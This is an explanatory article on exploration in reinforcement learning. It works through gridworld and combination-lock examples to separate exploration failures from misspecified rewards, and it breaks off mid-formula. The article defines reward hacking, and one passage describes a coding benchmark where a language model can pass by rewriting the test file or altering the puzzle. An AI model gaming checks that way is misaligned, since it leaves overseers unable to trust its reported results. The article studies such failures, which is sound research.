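# Exploration in reinforcement learning: state coverage, convergence and shortcuts under misspecified rewards

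## What is exploration, and how does an exploration failure differ from a wrong reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. The agent tries actions, receives rewards, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards, without being shown the right one. Researchers have used the method for game-playing programs and robot controllers, and developers now use it to train language models further after their initial training on text.

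An agent of this kind learns nothing about options it never tries. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that every decision both earns something now and produces data for later decisions, and that a choice that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other. Exploitation means taking the action that currently looks best, and exploration means trying the others. The exploration rule is the part of the learning algorithm that decides when and how the agent explores.

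Agents often learn a shortcut, a behaviour that collects reward quickly or easily without doing the intended task. Sometimes this is an exploration failure, meaning the agent never found a behaviour that earns more reward. In other cases the reward is wrong, so the shortcut earns the most reward and even a perfect learner would take it. The two problems need different remedies, but they may look the same to someone who only watches the trained agent.

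### A grid with one goal and two pits

The difference is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes such a problem in a browser tool for undergraduates, where an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. S marks the start, G the goal, P a pit and W a wall.

```
S  .  .  .  .
.  W  .  P  .
.  .  .  W  .
.  P  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  G
```

The agent's *state* is the cell it stands on. Its *actions* are the four moves up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall or off the board leaves it in place. A move into the goal gives a *reward* of +10, a move into a pit gives −10, and either one ends the episode (one walk from start to finish). Every other move gives −0.1. The board is deterministic, so the same move from the same cell always has the same result. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability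 of taking each action.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards along the walk with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95 here, so each step of delay takes 5% off a reward. When Jueng set γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward counted, the agent never solved the board, because any move from a cell not next to the goal earned only the penalty for moving.

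### How the agent learns, and how it explores

The tool runs Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. That number, the *Q-value* Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the cell where the agent landed, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

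Suppose the table starts at zero and α is 0.3, the tool's default. The first time the agent steps into the goal, the entry for that final move rises to 0.3 × 10 = 3. The entry for the move before it rises only when the agent comes through a second time, to about 0.8, because the next cell now has a positive value. The goal's value spreads backwards, one cell per visit, until it reaches the start. If the agent never steps into the goal, the goal's reward never enters the table.

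Jueng's agent explores with epsilon-greedy, the most common rule in introductory courses. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the best-rated action, and with probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. Because the random pick can also land on the best-rated action, an agent with four actions and ε = 0.3 takes the best-rated one 77.5% of the time and each of the other three 7.5% of the time. Those percentages stay the same whether the agent has tried an action a thousand times or never. Epsilon-greedy is a form of random exploration, which adds noise to the current policy without measuring what is still unknown.

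The maximum in the update makes Q-learning an *off-policy* method. The agent picks 30% of its actions at random but learns the values of the greedy policy, which always takes the best-rated action. An *on-policy* method learns the values of the policy that produced the data, including its random actions. Jueng tested the extreme case by setting ε to 1 on the original board, so the agent moved entirely at random. The greedy policy in the table still reached the best possible return within 600 episodes, although progress was slower and noisier.

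Many later methods don't keep such a table. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters to make actions with better-than-average returns more probable and the rest less so. The agent explores because it samples each action at random from the policy's current probabilities. Group Relative Policy Optimization (*GRPO*), a policy-gradient method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average reward. Answers above the average become more likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no learning signal.

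Q-learning on a finite problem eventually finds the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Jueng checked the tool against value iteration, which computes exact values from the known rules of the board without exploring. After 50,000 episodes with a shrinking learning rate, the learned policy chose an optimal action in 98.5% of the non-terminal cells on average. The remaining errors were in cells far from the start that the agent had rarely visited, so the implementation is sound and its errors come from too little data.

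### What each route is worth

The shortest way to the goal takes eight moves, seven at −0.1 and a last one that pays +10. Its value at the start is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = −0.603 + 6.983 = 6.380

A pit is four moves away. If falling in pays R, the route to the pit is worth

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × R = −0.285 + 0.857 R

With the original R of −10, that comes to −8.86, so an optimal agent doesn't go there. At R = +5 it is 4.00, still well below 6.38, and at R = +20 it is 16.86. Setting the values of the two routes equal gives R = 7.774, the same threshold Jueng found by bisection.

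Every shortest route to the goal reaches a cell beside a pit on its third move. The routes to the pit and to the goal earn the same reward up to that cell. From there, the agent can enter the pit and receive R immediately, or take five more moves to the goal, which return −0.371 + 8.145 = 7.774. The pit is therefore the better choice when R is above this threshold.

### The same walk into the pit, twice

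Jueng then changed only the pit's reward and trained for 600 episodes at ε = 0.3 with ten random seeds (repetitions that differ only in their random numbers).

| Reward for a pit | Value of the goal route | Value of the pit route | Best policy under this reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (original) | 6.38 | −8.86 | goal | goal |
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | goal | pit, 10 of 10 seeds |
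| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | pit | pit, 10 of 10 seeds |

The agent behaves the same way on both edited boards. This behaviour is optimal under the reward on the +20 board, but on the +5 board it misses more than a third of the available return.

At +5, the agent's early wandering tends to end in a pit, because the pits are close to the start and falling into one ends the episode. The first fall raises the rating of the move into the pit, and over the next episodes that value spreads to the surrounding cells. From then on, the highest-rated moves lead toward the nearest pit. On every shortest route from the fork to the goal, four of the five moves lead away from the pits, against the ratings, and epsilon-greedy makes each of these with probability 0.075. The chance of making all four is about one in 32,000, and a run lasts 600 episodes. This is only a rough estimate of the scale, since it ignores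 detours and the somewhat better odds before the ratings settle.

It also agrees with Jueng's record that 100% of training episodes on the +5 board ended in a pit. If that figure is exact, no agent ever collected the goal's +10, so raising the goal's reward to +1000 would not have changed any entry in the table. A designer who raised the reward because the agent ignored the goal would be fixing the wrong problem.

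In an exploration failure, such as the run at +5, the agent settles on a behaviour that is suboptimal under the reward as written because it has not sampled a better one often enough. Jueng admits to first mistaking this run for a case of a bad reward.

This single-author teaching paper offers limited evidence, because it studies a tiny deterministic problem and reports the pit runs at only one value of ε and one length of training. It doesn't show how much more noise or how many more episodes the agent would need to get unstuck at +5. The values of the routes don't depend on the runs, though, and anyone can check them with a calculator.

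### The +5 reward is also wrong

Designers seldom have a formula for what they want, so they train the agent on something close to it. This is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the designer wants, and the agent does not see it. A proxy is *misspecified* if it ranks some behaviours differently from the true reward. *Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that the true reward rates poorly. On the board, the original −10 can stand for the true reward, since the designer put the pits there as hazards, and the two edited figures are proxies.

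Jueng calls the +5 run an exploration failure and "not reward hacking", and reserves "reward hacking" for the +20 run. Jueng is right to separate the causes, but the +5 run fits both labels. Its agent collects proxy reward by walking into a hazard worth −8.86 under the true reward, which is reward hacking by the definition just given.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite order. Their example is a robot with three rooms to clean, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because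 it never reverses the owner's preferences.

By this standard the +5 reward is hackable, because it reverses the true reward's ranking of two behaviours. An agent that wanders the board forever gets a return of −0.1 / 0.05 = −2 under both rewards. An agent that falls into a pit gets −8.86 under the true reward, which is worse than wandering, but 4.00 under the +5 proxy, which is better. Skalse and colleagues also note that not all known cases of reward hacking are optimal under the proxy, and that convergence to suboptimal policies is a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. Their definition therefore does not assume that the agent finds the optimum.

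Under their main theorem, if every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. Practically any proxy is therefore wrong about some pair of behaviours, so calling a reward wrong tells us little. It is more useful to know whether an error changes which behaviour is best, which happens here at the 7.774 threshold. The +5 proxy misjudges pits but still ranks the goal highest, while the +20 proxy does not.

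The +5 board shows that a reward error can do damage even when the best outcome still ranks first. With the same exploration rule and the same ε, the agent finds the goal easily when a pit gives −10 instead of +5, so whether an agent explores enough depends partly on the reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for policy-gradient training. It distinguishes two harmful kinds of reward error. In the first, a bad output gets a higher proxy reward than the best output, and training drives the policy towards it. In the second, a bad output gets a middling proxy reward, lower than the best output's, but the policy produces it far more often and can stall there for a long time. The +5 pit looks like the second kind, though the proof covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, not Q-learning on a board.

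### Comparing the agent with the best policy under the written reward

To tell whether the reward is at fault, we can compare the value of the learned policy with that of the best possible policy, both measured under the reward exactly as written. If the learned policy's value is lower, the fault lies in the agent's exploration or learning. If the values are equal and the behaviour is still unwanted, the reward is at fault.

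The learned and computed policies must be compared by their values, because boards like this one often have several equally good routes. A learned policy that turns left where the computed one turns right may be no worse. For the same reason, Jueng counts any optimal action as correct.

The reward can still be wrong when there is a gap between the two values. If one pit paid +8 and the other +20, an agent stuck at the +8 pit would fail the test because it explored too little, but better exploration would send it into the other pit. Whoever runs the test should therefore also check what the computed best policy does.

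Conversely, correctly fixing the reward can turn a wrong-reward problem into an exploration failure, with no visible effect on behaviour. On the +20 board, a designer could leave the pits unchanged and raise the goal's reward above about 25, which makes the goal the best destination again. But an agent that never reaches the goal never receives the new reward, so it would probably keep falling into pits, just as at +5.

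The test classifies failures by whether the shortcut is optimal under the proxy. If we also distinguish them by whether the agent ever sampled something better, there are four cases for an agent that has settled on a shortcut. In the first row of the table below, "better" means better under the proxy. In the second row, nothing beats the shortcut under the proxy, so "better" means better under the true reward.

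| | Agent sampled the better behaviour rarely or never | Agent sampled it often |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut is not optimal under the proxy** | Exploration failure, as with the +5 pit. Wider exploration can help. | Optimisation failure. The data contain the better behaviour and the policy does not adopt it. More exploration adds data that the learner already fails to use. |
| **Shortcut is optimal under the proxy** | Wrong reward. If the agent did find the intended behaviour, training would steer it back to the shortcut. | Wrong reward. The agent has tried the intended behaviour and dropped it for something that pays more. |

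The +20 run belongs in the second row. Jueng does not report how often those agents reached the goal along the way, but that frequency does not affect the diagnosis.

Optimisation failure is easily mistaken for poor exploration. It rarely arises with a table of 100 entries, because one good experience directly updates the relevant entry. With a neural network, each update changes many estimates at once, and the agent can fail to learn from good experience. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) measures this failure by comparing the best experience an agent generated during training with the performance of its final policy. The best experience is the single highest-scoring episode in deterministic environments and the average of the top 5% of episodes in others. A large difference means that the agent found good behaviour but did not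 learn it.

Berseth trained two standard algorithms, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and PPO (an on-policy policy-gradient method), on a range of video games and simulated robots, and found that the agents' best experience was two to three times better than their learned performance. The gap was small on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that current methods handle well. The surprising result was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that researchers treat as a standard example of hard exploration, where the learned policy's score stayed near zero while the agent kept producing episodes that scored far higher.

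Luck and exploration noise explain part of the factor of two to three, so I would not read all of it as waste. In a game with random elements, the top 5% of episodes partly reflects luck. Berseth therefore repeated the comparison on deterministic games, which rule out that kind of luck, and still found a gap. On a simplified version of the game *Breakout*, epsilon-greedy's random moves kept knocking the agent off good paths, and the same policy without the noise came close to the best experience. Each experiment used four seeds. Even allowing for luck and noise, a stuck agent in a large environment is weak evidence of an exploration failure until someone has looked at what it sampled.

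### What can stand in where nobody can compute the optimum

Value iteration needs the full rules of the environment and a manageable number of states. It works on any small board, even when the agent is a language model, but not on a racing game or a coding task. Where it doesn't work, other comparisons can partly replace it.

Berseth's gap is one candidate, as it needs only a log of returns. It identifies optimisation failures well, but it cannot separate the two pit runs. On the +5 board, the best episode in the log is a direct walk to the pit, worth 4.00, and the learned policy is also worth 4.00. On the +20 board, both figures are 16.86. The gap is zero in both runs because the log has no record of any better option that the agent never tried.

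The missing information has to come from outside the agent, and the easiest source is a demonstration. Someone scripts the intended behaviour or performs it by hand in the environment, then adds up the proxy reward it earns. On the board, the intended route reaches the goal in eight moves and earns 6.38. The learned policy on the +5 board earns 4.00, less than the intended route, so it is certainly not optimal. On the +20 board the learned policy earns 16.86, so the proxy reward is higher for going to the pit than for following the intended route.

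A demonstration that earns more proxy reward than the agent proves that the agent's behaviour is suboptimal under that reward. A lower-scoring demonstration is less conclusive, because it shows only that the shortcut earns more proxy reward than that particular demonstration, and a more skilful one might have outscored the agent. This is a serious limitation for tasks that people do badly, such as controlling a robot with many joints.

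Designers can also examine the reward without training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks and applies them to reward functions from 19 publications on self-driving. One check tests whether the reward ranks two drives in the order people agree on. For a walk to the goal and a walk into the pit, the +5 reward passes this check and the +20 reward fails it, which matches the result of the full test. Another check takes a pattern of bad behaviour in a trained agent and tests whether the reward explicitly encourages it. This check would flag both boards, because a positive reward for falling into a pit encourages the fall even where reaching the goal earns more. It finds an error in the reward but does not establish that the error is why the agent fails.

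The survey suggests that such errors are common. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded the agent for following heuristics of good driving as well as for outcomes. One, for instance, penalised lane changes, which discouraged the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. They warn that such rewards can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the designer sees only the faster learning.

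Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the ranking check into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how closely a person's ranking of behaviours agrees with the ranking that a reward function implies, and it does not require anyone to write down the true reward. In their user study, people who had the coefficient were 41% more successful at picking reward functions that led to good policies than people who saw only the reward functions. The coefficient covers only behaviours that somebody thought to include in the ranking, so it cannot reveal a loophole that no one has imagined.

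Another approach compares the trained policy with an existing policy instead of the optimal one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts a definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2025. By this definition, reward hacking has occurred if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. This is practical when someone can measure the true reward afterwards, and it detects the outcome that matters most to the designer, but it cannot identify the cause. If the reference policy usually reaches the goal, the +5 agent and the +20 agent both count as hacking, to the same degree.

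Some language-model tasks make both the proxy reward and the true reward easy to compute. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a model an arithmetic puzzle inside two code files, one for the solution and one for the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success and 0 otherwise. The true reward depends on whether the arithmetic is right. A model can earn the proxy reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle's numbers, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

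Here we know the optimum without computing it, because no policy can average more than 1. A model that rewrites the test every time reaches that maximum, and so does a model that solves every puzzle. The shortcut is optimal under the proxy, so the fault is in the reward, but here the shortcut ties with honest work, whereas on the +20 board one policy was clearly best. Since the written reward is the same for honest work and tampering when both succeed, which one the model settles on depends on how often it samples each during learning and how reliably each earns the reward.

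## Which states does random exploration reach?

An agent that explores randomly mostly tries small variations on the actions it currently rates best. How far these variations take it depends on the rule that generates the noise and on the consequences of a wrong move.

### Three ways to add noise

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyses three common exploration rules. Below, A is the number of actions, Q(s, a) is the agent's current rating of action a in state s, and g is the action it rates highest in s.

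Epsilon-greedy: π(a | s) = (1 − ε) · 1[a = g] + ε / A

Softmax: π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Gaussian noise: π(a | s) ∝ exp(−(a − g)² / 2σ²)

The term 1[a = g] is 1 for the best-rated action and 0 for the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities must still be scaled to sum to 1.

Epsilon-greedy tries an action rated just below the best as rarely as one known to be disastrous. Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference in their ratings. With β = 1, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 5 gives about 148 to 1. The agent therefore avoids known hazards, but it is slow to correct a rating that is wrongly low. Gaussian noise suits continuous actions such as a steering angle. Small changes to the action are common, and a change of more than three standard deviations happens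 about once in 370 moves.

Like epsilon-greedy, the other two rules take no account of how often the agent has tried an action.

Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) point out in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that, with A actions available, epsilon-greedy takes any particular sequence of k exploratory actions with probability (ε/A)^k, so a given long sequence is unlikely even when ε is large. In their example, an agent starts at the top centre of an open grid and its current policy walks straight down. For ε up to 0.5, the agent hardly ever left a narrow band around that column. Even an agent that moved entirely at random took a great many steps to reach the bottom corners.

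### Two measures of coverage

The *state-visitation distribution* of a policy, which theory papers also call its occupancy measure, gives the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h of an episode:

d(s, a) at step h = P(s_h = s, a_h = a)

Counting visits in a log of episodes gives an estimate of how often the policy reaches each state. These counts include the effects of exploration noise, so they can differ a lot from those the greedy policy would produce.

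The *covering length* summarizes the distribution as the number of episodes the agent needs for at least a 50% chance of having visited every state-action pair. The rarest pair largely determines this number. If the agent visits some pair in one episode out of 1,000, it needs about 690 episodes for an even chance of visiting that pair at least once.

A short covering length is enough for learning. For deterministic problems, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs at most T × L time steps, where T is the episode length and L is the covering length. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) builds on an older result that the number of steps Q-learning needs grows polynomially with the covering length. Liu and Brunskill measure the covering length in time steps instead of episodes.

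Covering length is defined for a fixed exploration policy, but an epsilon-greedy policy changes as the agent's value estimates change. The same ε can therefore cover an environment well early in training and badly later.

### A lock with twenty steps

The standard example of bad coverage is the *combination lock*, a chain of states with two actions in each. In the version Foster and Rakhlin describe, the correct action moves the agent one state along and the wrong action ends the episode. The only reward comes after the last correct action. The agent does not know in advance which action is correct in each state.

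In a lock with 20 steps and two actions per step, an agent that acts uniformly at random opens the lock with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes its higher-rated action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, so its chance of opening the lock depends on the number of steps at which it rates the correct action higher.

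| How the agent acts | Chance of opening the lock | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 0.5²⁰ | 1 million episodes |
| ε = 0.1, best-rated action right at all 20 steps | 0.95²⁰ | 3 episodes |
| ε = 0.1, right at 16 steps and wrong at 4 | 0.95¹⁶ × 0.05⁴ | 360,000 episodes |
| ε = 0.1, right at 15 steps and wrong at 5 | 0.95¹⁵ × 0.05⁵ | 7 million episodes |
| ε = 0.1, wrong at all 20 steps | 0.05²⁰ | 10²⁶ episodes |

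An agent with wrong ratings does far worse than an agent with no ratings. With just five of 20 ratings wrong, epsilon-greedy already does worse than random play.

In the plain lock, every failed episode gives zero reward, so a table of ratings that starts at zero doesn't change until the agent has opened the lock once, as *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains for a similar construction. Until then, all actions tie. If the program breaks ties at random, the agent chooses uniformly among the actions and needs about a million episodes to open the lock. A programmer could easily, without noticing, write a program that always breaks ties in favor of the first action on its list. If that action is right at half the steps, the agent needs about 17 trillion episodes.

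Smaller rewards along the way can make the agent's ratings actively wrong. If leaving the lock early gives a small reward, and later rewards are discounted, the agent soon rates the wrong action best in every state it has visited. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests agents on a task built around this difficulty. The first action sends the agent into one of two locks, each with a single right action per step. Reaching the end of one lock gives a reward of 0.25, and reaching the end of the other gives 1. If an agent opens the lower-reward lock first, its greedy path then leads away from the better one.

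Adding noise doesn't always help, because it also makes the agent depart from choices it has learned correctly. At ε = 0.5, an agent with all 20 ratings right would still open the lock in only 0.3% of episodes. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) used a randomised lock with four actions and dead-end states. At 20 levels, choosing actions uniformly at random reached the reward about once in a million episodes. The same effect of noise may explain why DQN did best with an exploration fraction of only 0.001, which suggests that acting greedily explored that lock better than acting at random.

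The number of episodes needed grows quickly with the length of the chain. At 50 steps, choosing actions uniformly at random takes about 10¹⁵ episodes on average, while directed exploration takes at most 50 on a similar chain in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017).

### When random play covers well

On the lock, a single mistake loses all progress. Liu and Brunskill study a chain where the wrong action sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode, and random play does just as badly there. In the long run, random play visits each state about half as often as the one before it, so it rarely reaches the far end, even though an agent that knows the route can get there in only 20 moves.

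An open grid has about the same number of states, but there the agent can undo its moves. Liu and Brunskill call this property *locally symmetric actions*. For any two states, the actions that lead from the first to the second match actions that lead back with the same probabilities. A random walk then spreads its time fairly evenly. If S is the number of states and φ(s) is the long-run share of time in state s, their bound on the covering length in time steps is

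L ≤ 8A ln(4SA) × [ 2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1 ] × Σ 1/φ(s)

Here φ_min is the smallest share, and λ shrinks when a narrow passage separates one part of the environment from the rest. The last factor is a sum, which equals 625 on an open five-by-five grid without pits or a goal, where moves into the edge leave the agent in place and every cell gets 1/25 of the time. On the 20-step chain, the sum is about three million. The much smaller sum on the grid probably explains why Jueng's fully random agent could learn the original board in 600 episodes, although that board has pits and a goal that end the walk and break the symmetry.

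Liu and Brunskill extend the argument to two Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, death returns the player to an earlier point, much as the wrong action does on the chain. In *Pong*, where epsilon-greedy works well, the actions are roughly symmetric if the state includes only the angle of the incoming ball. That description leaves out the ball's speed and the edges of the court, so the Pong argument is more an intuition than a proof.

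Random play also covers well when the choice of action hardly affects what comes next. Dann and colleagues measure this with *multiplicative action variation*, the smallest number δ such that, for every state s, next state s′ and pair of actions a and b,

P(s′ | s, a) ≤ δ × P(s′ | s, b)

At δ = 1 all actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Each step can widen the difference between two policies by at most a factor of δ, so over H steps the difference is at most δ^H. The agent must also pick the right action on arrival, which epsilon-greedy does with probability at least ε/A. If some policy reaches a state-action pair with probability p, epsilon-greedy therefore reaches it with probability at least

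p × ε / (A δ^H)

With 20 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, epsilon-greedy visits each state-action pair at least 1/20 as often as any other policy could. The guarantee falls to about 1/53 at δ = 1.05 and about 1/66,000 at δ = 1.5. On the lock, one action always leads to a state that the other never reaches, so no finite δ exists and the guarantee disappears. Dann and colleagues use these ratios in their myopic exploration gap, which measures how easily random exploration around a policy reveals a better one.

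The case δ = 1 is the *contextual bandit*, in which the agent sees a situation, makes a choice and collects a reward, and the choice does not affect the next situation. Picking a news article for each new visitor to a website is roughly an example. Epsilon-greedy works on such problems, but not as well as possible. In Foster and Rakhlin's comparison, the reward lost over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) with epsilon-greedy and as √T with better methods. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000 over a million rounds. On the lock, by contrast, the loss from epsilon-greedy grows exponentially with the number of steps.

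### Lowering ε over time

Many training runs start with a high ε and lower it, so that the agent explores early and later acts on what it has learned. For a single repeated choice among K options, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the schedule

ε_t = (K log t / t)^(1/3)

and proves that the lost reward grows roughly as t^(2/3). With two options, ε is about 0.24 in round 1,000 and 0.03 in round one million. It keeps falling, but the total number of random picks grows without limit.

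The total number of random picks matters for convergence guarantees. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schedules under which the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often while its policy becomes greedy in the limit, a condition called GLIE. The survey gives the example of epsilon-greedy with ε falling to zero, but this meets the condition only if ε falls slowly enough. If ε = 1/t² at the t-th decision, the expected number of random picks over an unlimited run is less than two.

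Suppose the best-rated action is wrong at every step of the lock. The chance of opening it in one episode is then one in a million at ε = 1, one in nine million at ε = 0.9 and one in a trillion at ε = 0.5. Even if ε decreases slowly, nearly all of the chance of success comes in the first few episodes. Lowering ε changes how much the agent explores and when, but not how it departs from the best-rated actions, since all random sequences of a given length remain equally likely.

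Some schedules make ε depend on the state instead of on elapsed time. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) uses ε = 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s. A state with 10,000 visits gets an ε of 0.01, while a newly found state gets 1. The agent therefore acts almost greedily in familiar states and at random in new ones. This is close to directed exploration because it uses visit counts, but the agent still doesn't seek out rarely visited states.

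The guarantees from Dann and colleagues hold for an ε that stays fixed during training, and they leave decaying schedules to future work.

### Holding a random action for several steps

Dabney and colleagues kept ε the same but changed what the agent does when it explores. Their agent picks a random action and holds it for n steps, where the probability of each n is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of these holds last a single step, and about 3% last 20 steps or more. They compare this to the way some animals forage, with many short moves and an occasional long one in a straight line. In their tests on a chain, the agent rarely reached the distant rewards when holds were usually short, and it explored almost all the time when hold lengths were drawn uniformly from a very wide range.

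Holding an exploratory action for many steps can make the agent far more likely to open a lock. Suppose the right action is the same at all 20 steps, ε is 0.1 and the action the agent rates highest is wrong at every step. The agent opens the lock if it starts to explore at the first step (probability 0.1), picks the right action (0.5) and holds it for at least 20 steps (0.031). This happens about once in 640 episodes, whereas ordinary epsilon-greedy opens the lock once in 10²⁶.

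The gain depends on one action staying useful for many steps. If the right action varies at random from step to step, a long hold almost always fails. Dabney and colleagues expect ordinary epsilon-greedy to do better in this case, and also in mazes that turn every few steps and in grids full of mines. Short holds remain possible, so the agent can still produce every sequence of actions, and eventual convergence on finite problems is still guaranteed. Holding an action makes the agent explore somewhat less near its current path and take a few long excursions away from it.

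The method improved coverage and returns on four small tasks with sparse rewards, including a 23-by-23 grid with one reward on the far side. The gains were smaller on 57 Atari games. The median score of R2D2, a strong agent, rose from 16.4 to 17.8 on a scale where 1 is human level, and its average shortfall from human level fell from 0.102 to 0.077. The median for another agent, Rainbow, was 2.26 with ordinary epsilon-greedy and 2.30 with the method. Many of the games give frequent rewards, so an agent has less need for long excursions.

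*State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that using a fixed distribution to choose how long to hold each action was ineffective on complex tasks, especially those involving physical contact. Basing the choice on how novel the current state was worked better, though the method's inventors ran the comparison.

### When the noise changes the route

With an on-policy method, exploration noise affects which route the agent rates best as well as what it sees. The usual demonstration is the *cliff-walking* task, shown here on its common board of four rows and twelve columns, where S is the start, G is the goal and C is the cliff.

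```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) presents a version of the cliff-walking task in which each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1.

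SARSA is the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′, the action the agent actually takes next, replaces Q-learning's maximum. With a fixed ε, as the economics survey notes, SARSA therefore converges to the values of the epsilon-greedy policy instead of the optimal ones.

The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a detour along the top row takes 17. Without random moves the edge route is better, and Q-learning learns it. But an agent with ε = 0.1 passes eleven cells on that route where one of the four moves leads off the cliff, and it makes that move with probability 0.025 each time. It falls on roughly one attempt in four, which adds about 32 to the average penalty per episode. The total penalty on the edge route is then at least 45. On the detour the agent stands beside the cliff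 only at the start, so the penalty is about 20 plus a few wasted steps. SARSA therefore learns to stay away from the edge. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports the same difference between the two methods at ε = 0.3.

Random exploration samples states near the current path, so the choice of route also affects coverage. Q-learning keeps the agent on the cliff edge, where it keeps falling as long as ε stays above zero. SARSA moves the path away from the edge, so the agent visits it less often. Expected SARSA, a variant that averages over the possible next actions, quickly learned to avoid the cliff in the experiments in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015).

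A comparison with the best policy under the written reward would flag the SARSA agent, because its greedy route takes about 17 steps when 13 are possible. The reward isn't the cause, and the agent may have walked along the edge many times. Its ratings are correct for an agent that departs from its greedy choice on one move in thirteen, but not once that noise is switched off for the test. *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) notes that both methods can reach the optimal route if ε is reduced. The 2022 comparison of schedules also found that every algorithm it tested earned higher returns on cliff walking when ε fell with the number of visits than when ε stayed at 0.1. If an on-policy agent takes the long way round, the easiest check is to lower ε, train for longer and see whether the route changes.

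## When does epsilon-greedy stay on a suboptimal shortcut?

With enough time and suitable learning rates, epsilon-greedy always leaves a suboptimal shortcut in the end, as long as the problem is finite and ε stays constant. Proofs from the early 1990s show that Q-learning's ratings converge to the optimal values if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the learning rates α₁, α₂, … for each pair satisfy

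Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

Learning rates with an infinite sum let the agent correct a starting error of any size, and a finite sum of squares makes random variation in the rewards average out. A learning rate of 1/t at the t-th visit meets both conditions.

With a constant ε, the agent takes each of the A available actions with probability at least ε/A, so it keeps trying every action in every state, provided it can always return to every state. Nanda and Chen (2025) show in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* that this condition is necessary. If the agent leaves some states and can never return, its value estimates for them can stay wrong forever, because no later visit corrects them. When every training episode restarts from the same state, the condition holds for every state the agent can reach from there.

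With a constant ε, the agent that walked into the +5 pit would therefore eventually learn to prefer the goal. It is "stuck" only in the sense that this would take longer than anyone will train it. If ε falls to zero too quickly, the agent is not guaranteed to learn this even with unlimited training.

Nanda and Chen also bound how fast the ratings converge. Their agent uses a constant learning rate α, and when it isn't exploring uniformly it follows a softmax instead of the exact greedy choice. The part of the error that comes from the starting table shrinks by a factor of 1 − αc at each step, where

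c = ½ (ε/A)^r × μ × δ × (1 − γ)

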